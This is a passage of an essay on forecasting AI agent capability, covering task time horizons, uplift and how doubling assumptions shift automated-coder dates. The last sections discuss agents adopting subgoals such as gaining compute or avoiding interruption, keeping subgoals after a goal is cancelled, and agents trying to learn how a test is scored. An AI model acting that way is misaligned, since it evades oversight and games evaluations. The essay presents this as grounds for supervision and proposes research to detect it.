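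Suppose an agent working on a 167-hour project needs help after every ten hours' worth of work, and each problem takes a person 20 minutes to solve. The person would spend about 5.6 hours helping. If a better agent needs help half as often, but the remaining problems take 30 minutes each, that falls to 4.2 hours. If the person also spends ten hours specifying the project and judging the result, their total time falls from 15.6 hours to 14.2, a saving of only 9%.

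These figures are invented, and a better agent might also help to specify the project. But they show why AI Futures prefers uplift to time horizons. Uplift measures the time people save, although so far the forecasters have had to rely heavily on employees' own estimates of that time.

### Why one assumption moves the date by 22 years

There is a good argument that growth in horizons must eventually become faster than exponential. A system that could do any task a person can would have no maximum task length, so its horizon would be infinite, which doubling at a constant rate can never achieve. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the horizon can become infinite by a definite date. For example, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months.

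In AI Futures' model, the Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor controls how much harder each doubling of task length is than the last. The model measures difficulty in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. According to METR, changing this parameter alone can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

A simpler calculation shows why the effect is so large. Suppose the next doubling takes four months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

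| Doublings needed | Each takes 10% less | Each takes the same | Each takes 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 months | 40 months | 64 months |
| 15 | 32 months | 60 months | 127 months |

All three curves look similar over the first two or three doublings, so recent data can't easily distinguish them. Forecasters also disagree about how many doublings an automated coder needs, and the curves differ more as that number grows. Starting from 3.1 hours, ten doublings would bring the horizon to about 19 months of work, and fifteen to about 50 years. A forecaster could call either threshold a moderate assumption.

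### Whose goals a month-long task would serve

If the earliest date in the table is right, an agent will be able to finish four out of five month-long tasks by February 2028. METR would still have assigned every task, so the result wouldn't show whether the agent would set its own goal without being given one, or reject a goal it had been given. AI Futures' fears about loss of control rest on a separate claim, that companies are not on track to ensure that a superhuman AI researcher has the goals they intend.

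Someone could reply that this distinction becomes less useful as tasks get longer. An agent asked to repair the leap-year test has few choices to make. If the developer instead asks it to spend a month cutting the online shop's running costs, the agent might renegotiate with suppliers, remove a costly feature or move the shop's data to a cheaper host. Each of these would be a goal for several days and would involve smaller goals. If nobody reviews these goals, the agent will have chosen most of what it does that month. Some subgoals, such as getting more computing power or avoiding interruption, would help with almost any assignment, so an agent might adopt them whatever its developer asked for.

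This is a serious argument for supervising long tasks, because each unreviewed subgoal gives an agent another chance to go wrong. The agents at Hugging Face were still trying to pass their test when they set out to learn how it was scored. But a subgoal is still part of the assigned goal if the agent drops it when the original goal ends. If the developer said costs no longer mattered and the agent kept moving data, the subgoal would start to look like a goal of its own, provided the developer could rule out a misunderstanding or a habit from training. METR's tests can't detect this, because each run ends when the agent submits its work or runs out of budget. Researchers could look for it by cancelling the original goal halfway through a long job and recording which subgoals the agent still pursued.
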